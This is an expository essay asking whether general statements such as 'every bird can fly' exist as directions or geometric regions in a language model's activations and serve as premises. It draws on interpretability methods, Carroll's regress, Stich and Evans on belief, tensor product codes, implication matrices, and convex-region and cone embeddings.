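# Whether axioms exist as directions in a neural network's activations and can serve as premises

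## The claim, and what would make a vector a premise

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each word that might come next. Everything it computes in between consists of lists of numbers, called activations. Each list is a vector, which marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how these networks work inside, have found directions in that space that correspond to things such as a particular bridge, the colour of a piece on a game board, or the truth of a sentence.

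A bolder idea that builds on those findings is that axioms may also exist in the activations, as directions or other shapes, and that the network may reason from them as a person reasons from a written premise. An axiom is a general statement that a reasoner takes as given. No school of thought defends the whole idea. Its parts come from interpretability, cognitive science and philosophy, and one can accept some of them without the others.

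A model given the text "Every bird can fly. Tweety is a bird. Tweety can" will very likely continue with "fly". The first sentence is the axiom in this example. It is false, because penguins can't fly, but people often reason from false premises. While the model computed "fly", the axiom was in the prompt as a string of words. It may also have been in the activations, as a pattern that the early stages of the computation built from those words. The model might have given the same answer without the first sentence, because training left something equivalent in its weights, the fixed numbers that determine how it computes. Or it may have used no axiom at all and simply tends to put "fly" after "can".

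Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a related distinction between occurrent and dispositional beliefs. An occurrent belief is active at a given moment, and a network would hold it in its activations. A dispositional belief is available even when it isn't active, as when a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and a network would hold it in its weights. The thesis about directions concerns activations, so an axiom in the weights supports the thesis only if the network also represents it in its activations when the axiom is relevant.

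### Inside a running transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a layer as two steps: attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network works on each token's vector separately. Each step adds its output to the vector already there. After L layers the state of a token is therefore a running total,

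x_L = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L),

where x_0 is the starting vector, a_i is what attention adds in layer i, and m_i is what the small network adds. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, Chalmers puts its width at somewhere over 10,000 numbers per token. The prediction of the next token depends only on the last token's vector at the last layer. So the axiom may sit at the positions of "bird" and "fly" near the start of the prompt, but if it does any work, its effect has to travel from there to the final "can".

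A direction is a fixed vector d in the stream. To measure how far a state x lies along d, we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the products, written d·x. The linear representation hypothesis proposes that networks store concepts as directions. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the hypothesis as giving each concept its own vector, with the network's state being the sum of the vectors for all the concepts present. In the paper's two-dimensional example, if "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5].

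The best direction for detecting a concept in such a sum can differ from the vector that the network adds when the concept is present. "Dogs" alone scores 4.09 when measured along the "dogs" vector, but "dogs jump" scores 4.75 because "jump" adds to the score. Both score 3.78 when measured along [1.8, −0.6], which is at right angles to "jump".

A probe is a small classifier that finds a detecting direction through training. Researchers collect activations from many inputs, label each one for the feature they want to detect, and fit the classifier to the labels. In work that Chalmers reviews, Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with a network trained on the board game Othello, and their probes detected from the activations whether a given square held a black tile.

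Probes find patterns that correlate with something, but the model may not use those patterns. To learn what a pattern does, researchers change it. One way to do this is steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs. In the best-known case, Templeton and colleagues found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model talked about the bridge constantly.

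Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to find which ones an answer depends on. Meng and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answered "Paris". They then ran it again with the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" corrupted, so that it no longer answered "Paris", and copied activations from the first run into the corrupted one, one location at a time. If a copy restored "Paris", the answer depended on the activations at that location. The final token's activations in the last layer mattered most, as one would expect, followed by certain activations in a middle layer.

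### Encoding, binding and inference

The thesis contains three claims, and each can be true while the next is false. The encoding claim is that some pattern in the activations, such as a direction or a subspace (the set of all weighted sums of a few directions), corresponds to an axiom such as "every bird can fly". The binding claim adds that the pattern ties each part of the axiom to its role, with "bird" as the condition and "can fly" as what follows. The premise claim is that the model draws conclusions from this pattern together with other statements.

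Suppose that one direction is active exactly when the text has asserted that every bird can fly. That is encoding without binding, because the direction has no "bird" part that a later layer could compare with what the stream holds about Tweety. Chalmers allows that some features of this kind may correspond to whole propositions, and mentions one that seems to mark computer code as unsafe, but he rules out a separate feature for every proposition because there are too many propositions. A sum of concept vectors has a different and worse problem, because addition ignores order. McCoy and colleagues point out that "If P, then Q" would get the same sum as "If Q, then P". Likewise, "every bird can fly" would get the same sum as "everything that can fly is a bird", which is a different axiom.

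A model could also bind the parts of an axiom without drawing inferences from it. To translate "every bird can fly" into French, a model has to keep track of which word is the condition and which is the consequence, but it doesn't have to conclude that Tweety can fly. Similarly, the sentence "Tom wrongly thinks that every bird can fly" contains the whole axiom, but a careful reader will not use it as a premise. Chalmers makes the general point by distinguishing concepts, propositions and attitudes. A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing either an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if we know which proposition it represents, the system might hold it as a belief, a goal, a probability or a supposition.

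Researchers can be wrong even about the encoding claim. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and reached high accuracy, but their data contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had found something that only correlated with truth in the original data. Many properties do, such as being easy to verify online. Likewise, an apparent direction for "every bird can fly" could instead be a direction for birds, for sweeping statements, or for sentences from children's books.

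How much of the thesis someone expects to be true depends partly on their view of an old dispute about what neural networks are. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thought needs a system of symbols, in which expressions are built from parts and operations respond to how the parts are arranged. They thought a network could at best be the hardware that runs such a system. Paul Smolensky argued the same year that a network's exact laws are about its numbers, and that symbolic descriptions approximate those laws. Others expect networks to work without anything like symbols. Patricia and Paul Churchland, whom Chalmers cites, regard even belief and desire as crude terms from folk psychology.

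McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues have added new evidence to this dispute. They approximated the internal vectors of seven language models with the tensor product representation, an explicit formula for symbol structures that pairs each element with its position. In one of these models they studied arithmetic, logic, computer code and language in detail. They report that the formula can replace the network's own process of building its representations with little change in behaviour. This counts against the view that networks do without symbols on such tasks. It does less to decide between Smolensky's view and that of Fodor and Pylyshyn, because both would lead us to expect a good approximation. The evidence also bears mainly on encoding and binding, and a network could hold well-formed statements but reach its conclusions some other way.

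### Why a rule cannot always be one more premise

A premise is a statement from which, with others, one draws a conclusion. A rule of inference licenses the step and is not itself one of the statements. The distinction sounds pedantic until one tries to abolish it, as the Tortoise does in a dialogue that the journal *Mind* printed in 1895. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, starts with three sentences adapted from Euclid:

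- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: These two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: These two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles thinks it is obvious that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise asks him to imagine a reader who accepts A and B but doubts C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise offers to be that reader and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z.

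So Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept C, and he gladly does, provided that Achilles writes it in his notebook with A and B. Achilles then announces that Z follows, but it follows only for someone who also grants D: if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise will grant D too, once it is in the notebook. Achilles declares that logic will now force him to accept Z, and the Tortoise asks him to write that down as E. When the narrator returns some months later, the count has reached a thousand and one, with several million still to come.

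Adding statements to the list cannot make the Tortoise accept Z, since he can always ask why those statements together oblige him to. At some point someone has to draw the inference instead of adding another statement. The usual moral, as in Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox*, is that nothing can be derived from axioms without separate rules of inference. Winch, in a passage that appears in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, wrote that learning to infer means learning to do something. The dialogue is now a classic of the philosophy of logic, though it drew no published reply in Carroll's lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to it, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*.

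A network's residual stream could hold sentences as a notebook does, with one vector for "every bird can fly" and another for "Tweety is a bird". Storing these vectors does not produce the conclusion that Tweety can fly, and neither does adding a third vector for "if every bird can fly and Tweety is a bird, then Tweety can fly". The conclusion appears only when some layer takes vectors like these as input and adds one for "Tweety can fly" to the stream, and the weights determine whether a layer does this. However much a network represents, part of its inference therefore has to consist of operations that it carries out without representing them.

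But if operations can encode that much, they can also encode the axiom. Training might produce weights that add "can fly" to the vector of anything marked as a bird. Such a network would apply "every bird can fly" to each bird, even though no vector in it represents the general statement. Its answers about individual birds are therefore poor evidence that the axiom serves as a premise.

Carroll's regress does not refute the thesis, because "Every bird can fly" corresponds to A, a premise Achilles could simply write down. The regress is more of a problem for axioms of logic, such as modus ponens, the rule that from "if P then Q" and P one may infer Q. A network may well encode a statement of that rule, for instance while processing a logic textbook, and may sometimes use it, but it cannot rely on that statement for every inference. The claim that axioms exist as premises is therefore more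 plausible for conceptual and moral axioms than for logical ones.

### Stored rules and beliefs

The same puzzle arises about people. Speakers of English can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one, but few can state the rules they use. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, thought that they do not believe these rules. He called the states behind such judgements subdoxastic, meaning that they help to cause beliefs without being beliefs. Another of his examples comes from Béla Julesz's experiments on depth perception, in which each eye sees the same random pattern of dots, except that one patch is shifted sideways in one of the two copies. People see the patch in front of the other dots or behind them. Something in them must have measured the shift, but they cannot say why the patch looks nearer or farther.

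Stich distinguished beliefs from such states in two ways. People ordinarily have conscious access to their beliefs, and beliefs are what he called "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. In one of his examples, a linguist comes to believe that if a certain grammatical rule r holds, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will probably conclude that he is if she also believes r, but not if r is merely stored in her language faculty, however reliably it shapes her speech. The stored rule is connected to little besides understanding and judging sentences.

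Conscious access is hard to apply to a language model, but the ability to report a statement is a rough substitute. A person or model can report a statement without drawing inferences from it. A later text, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes someone who is disposed to judge that p and believes that if p then Chomsky is mistaken, but is not disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Similarly, a model might affirm "every bird can fly" whenever a user asks, but never use the statement for anything else.

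Stich's opponent, Gilbert Harman, counted everything that enters into inference as a belief, even stimulation of the retina. Stich agreed that inference probably extends that far, but he still distinguished states that can lead to only a few fixed conclusions from states that can lead to almost any conclusion. Similarly, we can call what a transformer layer does "inference" and still ask whether more than one process can use the axiom.

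Gareth Evans reached a similar view in 1981, and *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) retells his argument. A rat that has been sick after eating something avoids it afterwards, and one might casually say that it believes the food is poisonous. But a person with that belief can use it in indefinitely many projects. She can keep the food from her family or poison them with it, take a little every day to build up resistance, or take enough to fall ill and escape an obligation. The rat's state only makes it avoid the food, and calling that state a belief explains nothing further.

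Evans applied this to knowledge of language with a toy example of ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One theory of a speaker's understanding has 100 axioms, one per sentence. Another has 21: ten give what the names refer to, ten give what the predicates are true of, and one gives the rule that a sentence is true if the thing named satisfies the predicate. Both theories assign the same meanings to all 100 sentences, so Evans chose between them by looking at what causes the speaker's responses. If the 21-axiom theory is right, the speaker should have a state for each name and each predicate, and each state should be involved in understanding ten sentences. A speaker who has heard the parts should then understand new combinations, and a speaker who loses the ability to understand one sentence through injury should tend to lose others that share its words. Interpretability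 researchers, unlike neurologists, can cause the damage themselves by deleting a direction, then record what else fails.

Wright noticed that the theory has 21 axioms but Evans spoke of 20 states. A speaker whose states for names and predicates are in order already combines them properly, so the axiom about combination has no state of its own. Wright took this as an objection to Evans and used it to press another, asking why we should describe the speaker with axioms at all when we could list the 100 meanings and note which of them share a cause. The missing state also matters for the question about networks. Like the Tortoise's C, the 21st axiom is something the speaker complies with in every sentence, yet someone who searched the speaker's head for it would find nothing.

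Wright's own proposal allowed an even looser link between axioms and internal states. He compared the theorist to someone who tries to explain how pigeons find their way home by first writing a program that would do the job, then asking how the bird embodies it. He thought the program's axioms need not match the bird's states one to one. Similarly, failing to find a single direction for "every bird can fly" would not prove that the network lacks the information. Even if the network has the information, it need not be in any form that works as a premise.

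More recently, Herrmann and Levinstein have turned these ideas into four requirements for belief in language models, which an internal pattern can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy requires that what one decodes from the pattern be mostly right on matters where the model ought to know the answer. Coherence requires that a model that strongly believes "Paris is in France" strongly disbelieve its negation, and that rewording a sentence not change how strongly the model believes it. Uniformity requires that one method of decoding work across subjects such as cities, numbers and plants. Use requires that the model rely on the pattern when it produces its output. They illustrate use with a prompt about leaving the house in the rain with a choice of an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model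 then recommends the newspaper instead of the umbrella, that is evidence of use, and it also illustrates how a statement can serve as a premise.

Unlike a belief, however, a premise can be something the reasoner knows is false. Chalmers lists supposition as a separate attitude. For example, one can suppose that it is raining in order to conclude that if it is raining, the match will be off. A premise therefore should not be required to be accurate. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a model might take account of a premise in its prompt. It might treat whatever the text asserts as true, or it might disregard the assertion and rely on its own degree of belief in the statement. Only the first kind of model could reason from "every bird can fly" when its training data include many examples of penguins, which cannot fly.

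Chalmers also wants a full account to log a system's reasons as well as its attitudes over time, with links from earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped produce. To claim that an axiom serves as a premise is to claim that a link of this kind runs from the axiom to the conclusion.

### Six criteria and three networks

Imagine three networks, each of which completes "Tweety is a bird. Tweety can" with "fly".

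The premise network has a pattern in its residual stream for "every bird can fly", either because the sentence appeared earlier in the prompt or because the weights supplied it. A later layer compares the condition in that pattern (being a bird) with the information about Tweety in the stream. If they match, the layer adds the consequence (being able to fly) to Tweety's vector.

In the rule network there is no such pattern. One layer performs the update

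x′ = x + g(b·x) f,

where b is a direction that detects "bird", f is the direction for "can fly", and g is zero unless b·x is large. Both b and f are fixed in the weights. One could write the premise network's update in the same form, x′ = x + g(c·x) q, except that it takes c and q from the stream while it runs, c from the axiom's condition and q from its consequence. Replace the axiom with "every bird can swim" and q changes, so that the same weights now produce "Tweety can swim".

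The bias network raises the score of the word "fly" whenever the previous word is "can".

Six criteria distinguish these networks: specific content, bound parts, combination with a second premise, support for modus tollens, retractability, and use across many tasks. They draw on Stich, Evans and the standards for belief, and like those standards, they can be met to varying degrees.

A premise has specific content, so the pattern should be present for "every bird can fly", however it is worded, and absent for "some birds can fly" or "every bird can sing". The bias network fails this test because it also outputs that a trout can fly. The rule network gives the right answers about trout and birds, but a search of its stream finds patterns only for "bird" and "can fly", not for the general statement. Harding, whose work Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, adds that a representation must be capable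 of misrepresenting. For an axiom, this means the pattern could be wrongly present after the model processes "few birds can fly", and the model would then make the errors one would predict.

Reversing the axiom tests whether its parts are bound. If we replace "every bird can fly" with "everything that can fly is a bird", the premise network should stop inferring that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, and start inferring that something is a bird because it can fly. The rule network still infers that Tweety can fly.

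Combining the axiom with a second premise is a weak test in its simplest form, because both the premise network and the rule network go from "Tweety is a bird" to "Tweety can fly", even if a made-up name replaces Tweety. Stich's example about Chomsky suggests a better second premise, "If every bird can fly, the aviary needs a roof." The premise network can match the axiom, as a statement, to the if-clause and conclude that the aviary needs a roof, while the rule network has no such statement to match.

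Modus tollens infers that P is false from "if P then Q" and the falsity of Q. For example, if every bird can fly and Pingu cannot, then Pingu is not a bird. The rule network cannot draw this conclusion because its update only goes from "bird" to "can fly". Failure on this test is weaker evidence than success because, as in Carroll's argument, a network may hold the axiom as a premise but lack the operation needed to apply modus tollens to it. Success is not decisive either, since training could have installed a second rule that goes from "cannot fly" to "not a bird".

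Retractability is the ability to take the axiom back. If we tell the premise network "Forget that; some birds cannot fly", the pattern should disappear, along with the conclusion about Tweety, but the information that Tweety is a bird should remain. In the rule network, the axiom is in the weights, which a sentence in the prompt does not change. Some other mechanism could still block the rule's effect, so a withdrawn answer alone is weaker evidence than a withdrawn answer and a vanished pattern together. A model that relies on its own degree of belief, in the distinction Schouten and colleagues draw, may also keep its conclusion after a retraction, which would show that the sentence in the prompt was never its premise.

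The remaining criterion, use across many tasks, comes from Evans's example of the rat. The same pattern should matter when the model answers a question about Tweety, designs an aviary, spots a contradiction in a story about a flightless sparrow, or plans how to catch an escaped parrot. A large network could produce the same behavior with a separate built-in rule for each task, much as the theory with 100 axioms gives the same results as the theory with 21. By Evans's test, the tasks share a premise if removing one pattern from the stream impairs them all, but not if each has to be disrupted separately.

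## Ways to write a general statement in vector space

Several mathematical encodings separate the condition of "every bird can fly" from its consequence, as the premise network requires, but each has its own drawbacks. These are easiest to see in small examples, starting with "if P then Q" and vectors of two numbers.

### From sums to bound pairs

Let p = (2, 1) stand for P, q = (0, 3) for Q, and k = (1, 0) for the form "if … then". Adding these concept vectors gives k + p + q = (3, 4) for both "if P then Q" and "if Q then P", so no later layer can distinguish the two statements.

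One could mark the order with weights by counting the consequence twice, so that the two statements become k + p + 2q = (3, 7) and k + q + 2p = (5, 5). But the weight on a concept may already mean something else, such as how confident the model is that it is present. One could also give each word a separate vector for each position, such as "P as condition" and "P as consequence". McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that language models do this, because a model would have to learn a vector for every combination of word and position. With 50,000 words and 20 positions, it would have to learn a million vectors.

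The tensor product representation, which Smolensky introduced in 1990, builds the combined codes by a rule instead. Each element of a structure, called a filler, has a vector f, and each position, called a role, has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is the table of all products of an entry of f with an entry of r, and the code for the whole structure is the sum of these tables. Take a = (1, 0) as the role vector for the condition and c = (1, 1) for the consequence. Written row by row, the two conditionals are:

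- "If P then Q": p ⊗ a + q ⊗ c = [(2, 0), (1, 0)] + [(0, 0), (3, 3)] = [(2, 0), (4, 3)]
- "If Q then P": q ⊗ a + p ⊗ c = [(0, 0), (3, 0)] + [(2, 2), (1, 1)] = [(2, 2), (4, 1)]

The codes now differ, and we can recover the fillers with a simple calculation called unbinding. To find the condition, we need a vector u with u·a = 1 and u·c = 0, which is (1, −1). Multiplying each row of the first table by u gives (2, 1), which is p. The second table gives (0, 3), which is q. For the consequence, u is (0, 1), which gives q from the first table and p from the second. Using the role vector a in place of (1, −1) would give (2, 4) from the first table, which is p + q. As with "dogs" and "jump" earlier, the best vector for reading something out is not always the one used to store it.

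Unbinding is exact when the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If c were (2, 0), which is 2a, the code for "if P then Q" would be (p + 2q) ⊗ a, and we could recover only the mixture p + 2q. If c were equal to a, we could recover only the plain sum p + q. Role vectors of two numbers allow only two independent roles, so adding a third role, such as the person who asserts the conditional, would require vectors of three numbers. In practice, unbinding can still be accurate when the roles are not quite independent, as McCoy and colleagues note, citing earlier work by Haley and Smolensky.

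A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, with no visible tables in it. McCoy and colleagues therefore use the formula

W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b,

which writes the table out as a list, here (2, 0, 4, 3), multiplies it by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b. W stretches and rotates the code, so the structure may be present even though nobody could see it in the numbers. As long as W never gives two tables the same code, someone who knows W and b can undo them and then unbind. This is harder when space is short. Fillers of 1,000 numbers and roles of 20 make a table of 20,000 entries, and if the residual stream holds only 10,000 numbers per token, W has to compress the table. Exact recovery is then possible only for a limited range of structures.

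Vector symbolic codes avoid such growth by using a binding operation whose result has no more entries than the filler. One such operation, circular convolution, combines (f₁, f₂) and (r₁, r₂) into (f₁r₁ + f₂r₂, f₁r₂ + f₂r₁). Both entries are sums of entries in the table f ⊗ r, so this code is a special case of the formula above, with a particular W and b = 0. The same is true of every code whose binding operation is linear in the filler and in the role. In our example, "if P then Q" becomes (5, 4) and "if Q then P" becomes (3, 6). The two statements still have different vectors, but two numbers cannot store two arbitrary fillers of two numbers each. Unbinding therefore returns a noisy filler, which the network has to match to the nearest known filler.

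These codes satisfy the binding claim but don't settle the premise claim, because a table such as [(2, 0), (4, 3)], like a sentence in Achilles' notebook, produces no conclusion by itself.

### An implication as a matrix

Another code does part of the inference itself. Instead of binding p and q to roles, bind q to p. The resulting table, q ⊗ p, is also written q pᵀ. If we call this matrix M and multiply a state x by it, we get

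Mx = q (p·x).

Multiplying x by M gives q scaled by how far x lies along p. For example, suppose p and q are the perpendicular unit vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then M = [(0, 0), (1, 0)], and Mp = (0, 1) = q. This single multiplication carries out modus ponens, and it is also unbinding, with the condition in the place of the role.

Suppose that negating a vector negates its statement, so −p means "not P" and −q means "not Q". Then M(−p) = −q, so the matrix for "if P then Q" also maps "not P" to "not Q". This is the fallacy of denying the antecedent, like concluding that a bat can't fly because it isn't a bird. Any matrix that sends p to q also sends −p to −q, so changing the entries of M can't avoid the fallacy.

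The transposed matrix, Mᵀ = p qᵀ, reverses the implication. It sends −q to −p, which is modus tollens, but it also sends q to p, which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

| Given | Multiply by | Result | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | M | Q | modus ponens (valid) |
| not P | M | not Q | denying the antecedent (invalid) |
| not Q | Mᵀ | not P | modus tollens (valid) |
| Q | Mᵀ | P | affirming the consequent (invalid) |

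A network that used M and Mᵀ would therefore treat "if P then Q" as "P if and only if Q".

Adding a threshold to the update prevents the fallacies. The small networks inside a transformer's layers contain non-linear units, and a common kind outputs zero for every negative input. With such a unit, the update becomes q · max(0, p·x). It still returns q when x = p, but it returns zero when x = −p, which is correct because "not P" implies nothing about Q.

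With the threshold, the unit works in only one direction. A matrix has a transpose, but the thresholded unit has no built-in counterpart, and it does nothing when it receives −q. Modus tollens therefore needs a second unit, −p · max(0, −q·x), and training might produce one unit without the other. The two units can also interfere when the facts contradict the axiom. If the state is p − q, meaning that P is true and Q is false, one unit adds q and the other adds −p. The new state is zero, which no longer represents either fact.

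Thresholds also make effects harder to predict. A network might ignore weak signals by using q · max(0, p·x − 0.5). A signal of 0.4p then has no effect on its own, so someone who tested two such signals separately would conclude that neither matters. Together, they make 0.8p and add 0.3q.

Another way to avoid the fallacies, which needs no threshold, is to give "not P" and "not Q" their own directions, n_P and n_Q, at right angles to p, to q and to each other. The matrix q pᵀ + n_P n_Qᵀ sends p to q and n_Q to n_P, which are the two valid inferences, and it avoids the two invalid ones by sending q and n_P to zero. But this uses twice as many directions, and the geometry no longer prevents a state from containing both P and "not P" at full strength.

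### One region inside another

"Every bird can fly" is about indefinitely many things. A natural picture of it treats each thing as a point and each concept as a region, so that the axiom is true when the region for birds lies inside the region for things that can fly. Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2025), in *Neural Reasoning for Sure Through Constructing Explainable Models*, use spheres. "All X are Y" holds when

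distance between the centres + radius of X ≤ radius of Y.

Suppose birds are the points in a disc with centre (0, 0) and radius 3, and fliers are the points in a disc with centre (1, 0) and radius 5. The centres are 1 apart, and 1 + 3 is less than 5, so the birds' disc lies inside the fliers' disc and every bird can fly. Tweety, at (2, 1), is in both discs. Pingu, at (7, 0), is outside the fliers' disc and so must be outside the birds' disc, which is modus tollens. A bat at (5, 0) is a flier but not a bird, so the discs don't support affirming the consequent or denying the antecedent.

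Chains of such statements need no further rule. If the sparrow region lies inside the bird region, and the bird region lies inside the flier region, then the sparrow region lies inside the flier region because of what "inside" means. Carroll's Tortoise would find it hard to accept the first two drawings and refuse the third. A network would still need an operation that checks whether a point is inside a region.

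Dong and colleagues used the picture to build a program that tests syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Each of these statements has one of four forms: every X is a Y, at least one X is a Y, no X is a Y, or at least one X is not a Y. "No X is a Y" means that the distance between the centres of the two spheres is at least the sum of their radii. To test an argument, the program tries to arrange three spheres so that the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If it fails, it classifies the argument as valid, and the researchers prove that one round of attempts is enough. Without training data, it correctly classified all 256 types of syllogism, 24 as valid and 232 as invalid, in spaces of nine different sizes from 2 to 3,000 dimensions.

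The earlier *Sphere Neural Networks for Rational Reasoning* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2024) went further and suggested that ordinary networks hallucinate because their vectors have no radius. Its results show that spheres suffice for syllogisms in a system that was designed for them and receives its premises already translated into relations between spheres, but they do not establish why ordinary networks hallucinate. An ordinary network can also draw boundaries, because every threshold marks off a region.

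Containment works poorly for regions defined by a single direction, though. Suppose a state counts as "bird" when b·x ≥ 1 and as "can fly" when f·x ≥ 1, with b = (1, 0) and f = (0.8, 0.6). The state (2, 0) scores 2 and 1.6, so it is a bird that can fly. The state (2, −2) also scores 2 on "bird" but only 0.4 on "can fly". Such exceptions exist whenever b and f point in different directions, because moving far enough along the boundary of "bird" makes f·x too low. So if probes find different directions for "bird" and "can fly", the axiom that birds can fly cannot hold throughout the space. It may still hold for every state the network actually produces, but that would be a regularity that earlier layers created, not a relation between the two directions.

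Boxes are more flexible than discs. One box lies inside another if, in every coordinate, its lower corner is at least as high as the other's and its upper corner is at most as high. The overlap of two boxes is also a box, so a code made of boxes can represent "nocturnal bird" as the overlap of "nocturnal" and "bird". A code made of discs has no disc for "nocturnal bird", because two overlapping discs share a lens-shaped region.

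Balls, boxes and half-spaces are convex, meaning they contain the line segment between any two of their points. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert (2018), in *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?*, worked out much of what convex regions can express. They also represent relations, such as "is a parent of", as regions in a larger space, where each point joins the vectors of two things.

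Their positive result concerns what they call quasi-chained rules, in which each condition shares at most one variable with the conditions before it. "If X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z" is such a rule, because its two conditions share only Y. Convex regions can exactly represent any finite situation that obeys a set of such rules, and a new object placed anywhere in the space will obey the rules too. In the proof, each object has its own dimension, and each relation's region is the smallest convex region around its known instances.

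In the worst case, the number of dimensions can't be reduced much below one per object. One example has three objects, three properties and an axiom that nothing has all three properties. Each object lacks a different property and has the other two. On a line, one object lies between the other two. Those two share the property it lacks, so it must have that property too, because each property is a convex region. This violates the axiom. In a plane, the objects can be the corners of a triangle and the properties its sides, which have no point common to all three. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert show that n objects and n properties of this kind always need at least n − 1 dimensions. A residual stream with 10,000 dimensions would be too small for 20,000 such objects.

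Some consistent rules can't be represented with convex regions. If Ann is at 0 and Bob is at 1 on a line, a pair of people can be represented by two coordinates. "Is the same person as" is true of (0, 0) and (1, 1), and "is a different person from" is true of (0, 1) and (1, 0). The axiom is that no pair is in both relations. But (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between the first two points and also halfway between the other two, so both convex regions contain it, and someone at 0.5 would be both identical to and different from himself. Adding dimensions doesn't help, because the two midpoints coincide wherever Ann and Bob are.

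Applying a non-linear step before drawing the regions removes the problem. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert point out that an unrestricted non-linear step makes any knowledge base with a finite model representable, but the construction that proves this only lists the known facts and does not generalise to new ones. Transformer layers perform non-linear steps, so the impossibility results apply to the regions in a particular layer and not to the network as a whole.

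Treating a relation as a fixed shift, as some popular methods do, can produce wrong conclusions even from simple rules. Suppose that adding r to any wife's position gives a husband's position, and that every wife's position is some husband's position plus r. If r is 1 and a wife is at 1, then one husband is at 0 and another is at 2. The wife lies between them, so if the region for husbands is convex, it contains her too, and she is classed as a husband.

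A set of regions can also satisfy axioms for the wrong reasons. *Knowledge Base Embeddings* (Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues, 2024) compares several methods for turning axioms into regions and finds that many lack properties their inventors had claimed. One method represents both concepts and individuals as balls. The contradictory statements "nothing is an A" and "a is an A" can then both come out true, because an empty ball lies inside another empty ball. Regions may also satisfy statements that the axioms do not imply. Bourgaux and colleagues call a model strongly faithful if this never happens. Without faithfulness, finding a network's bird region inside its flier region would not tell us that the network had learned an axiom, because the regions might lie that way by chance.

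### Cones and negation

Negation is awkward to represent with convex regions because the space outside a ball, for example, is not convex. Wolter (2022), in *Faithful Geometric Models for Integrating Learning and Reasoning*, presents a solution that he developed with Özgür Özçep and Mena Leemhuis. It uses convex cones, which are regions that contain every weighted sum of their vectors when the weights are zero or more. Rays, subspaces and half-spaces bounded by a plane through the origin are all cones, so cones are a natural choice for a theory about directions. The negation of a cone X is its polar cone, the set of all vectors y with y·x ≤ 0 for every x in X.

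Let "bird" be the ray of points (x, 0) with x ≥ 0, and let "can fly" be the quadrant where both coordinates are at least 0. The ray lies inside the quadrant, so every bird can fly. "Not a bird" is then the ray's polar, the half-plane x ≤ 0, and "cannot fly" is the quadrant's polar, where both coordinates are at most 0. This second quadrant lies inside the half-plane, so whatever cannot fly is not a bird. The containment always reverses because a larger cone puts more conditions on its polar, so cones provide modus tollens without a second rule.

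They also leave some questions open. The point (−1, 1) is not a bird, and it is in neither "can fly" nor "cannot fly". The point (1, 1) can fly, but the geometry does not settle whether it is a bird. The two fallacies therefore don't arise. *Conceptual Orthospaces* (Leemhuis, 2023) argues that, under some natural restrictions, convex cones and a relaxed version of them are the only convex structures in ordinary space that support this kind of negation.

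But general cones do not obey the ordinary laws of "and" and "or". Take three rays in the plane, A along (1, 0), B along (1, 1) and C along (0, 1). "A or C" is the smallest convex cone that contains both A and C, which is the whole quadrant between them, and B lies inside it. So every B is A or C, yet no B is A and no B is C. In ordinary logic there would then be no Bs, just as there are no suspects if every suspect is in London or Paris but none is in London and none is in Paris. With these cones there can be Bs, because "A or C" includes the directions between A and C.

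The distributive law fails for cones, so *Orthologics for Cones* (2020) classes their logic as non-distributive. The law also fails for subspaces, as one can see by replacing the three rays with whole lines. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic RDF and Description Logic Reasoners* (2023) describes a system called Embed2Reason that performs logical operations directly on vectors, and notes that the distributive law fails there too. A network that represented concepts as subspaces and combined them in this way could not reliably reason by elimination.

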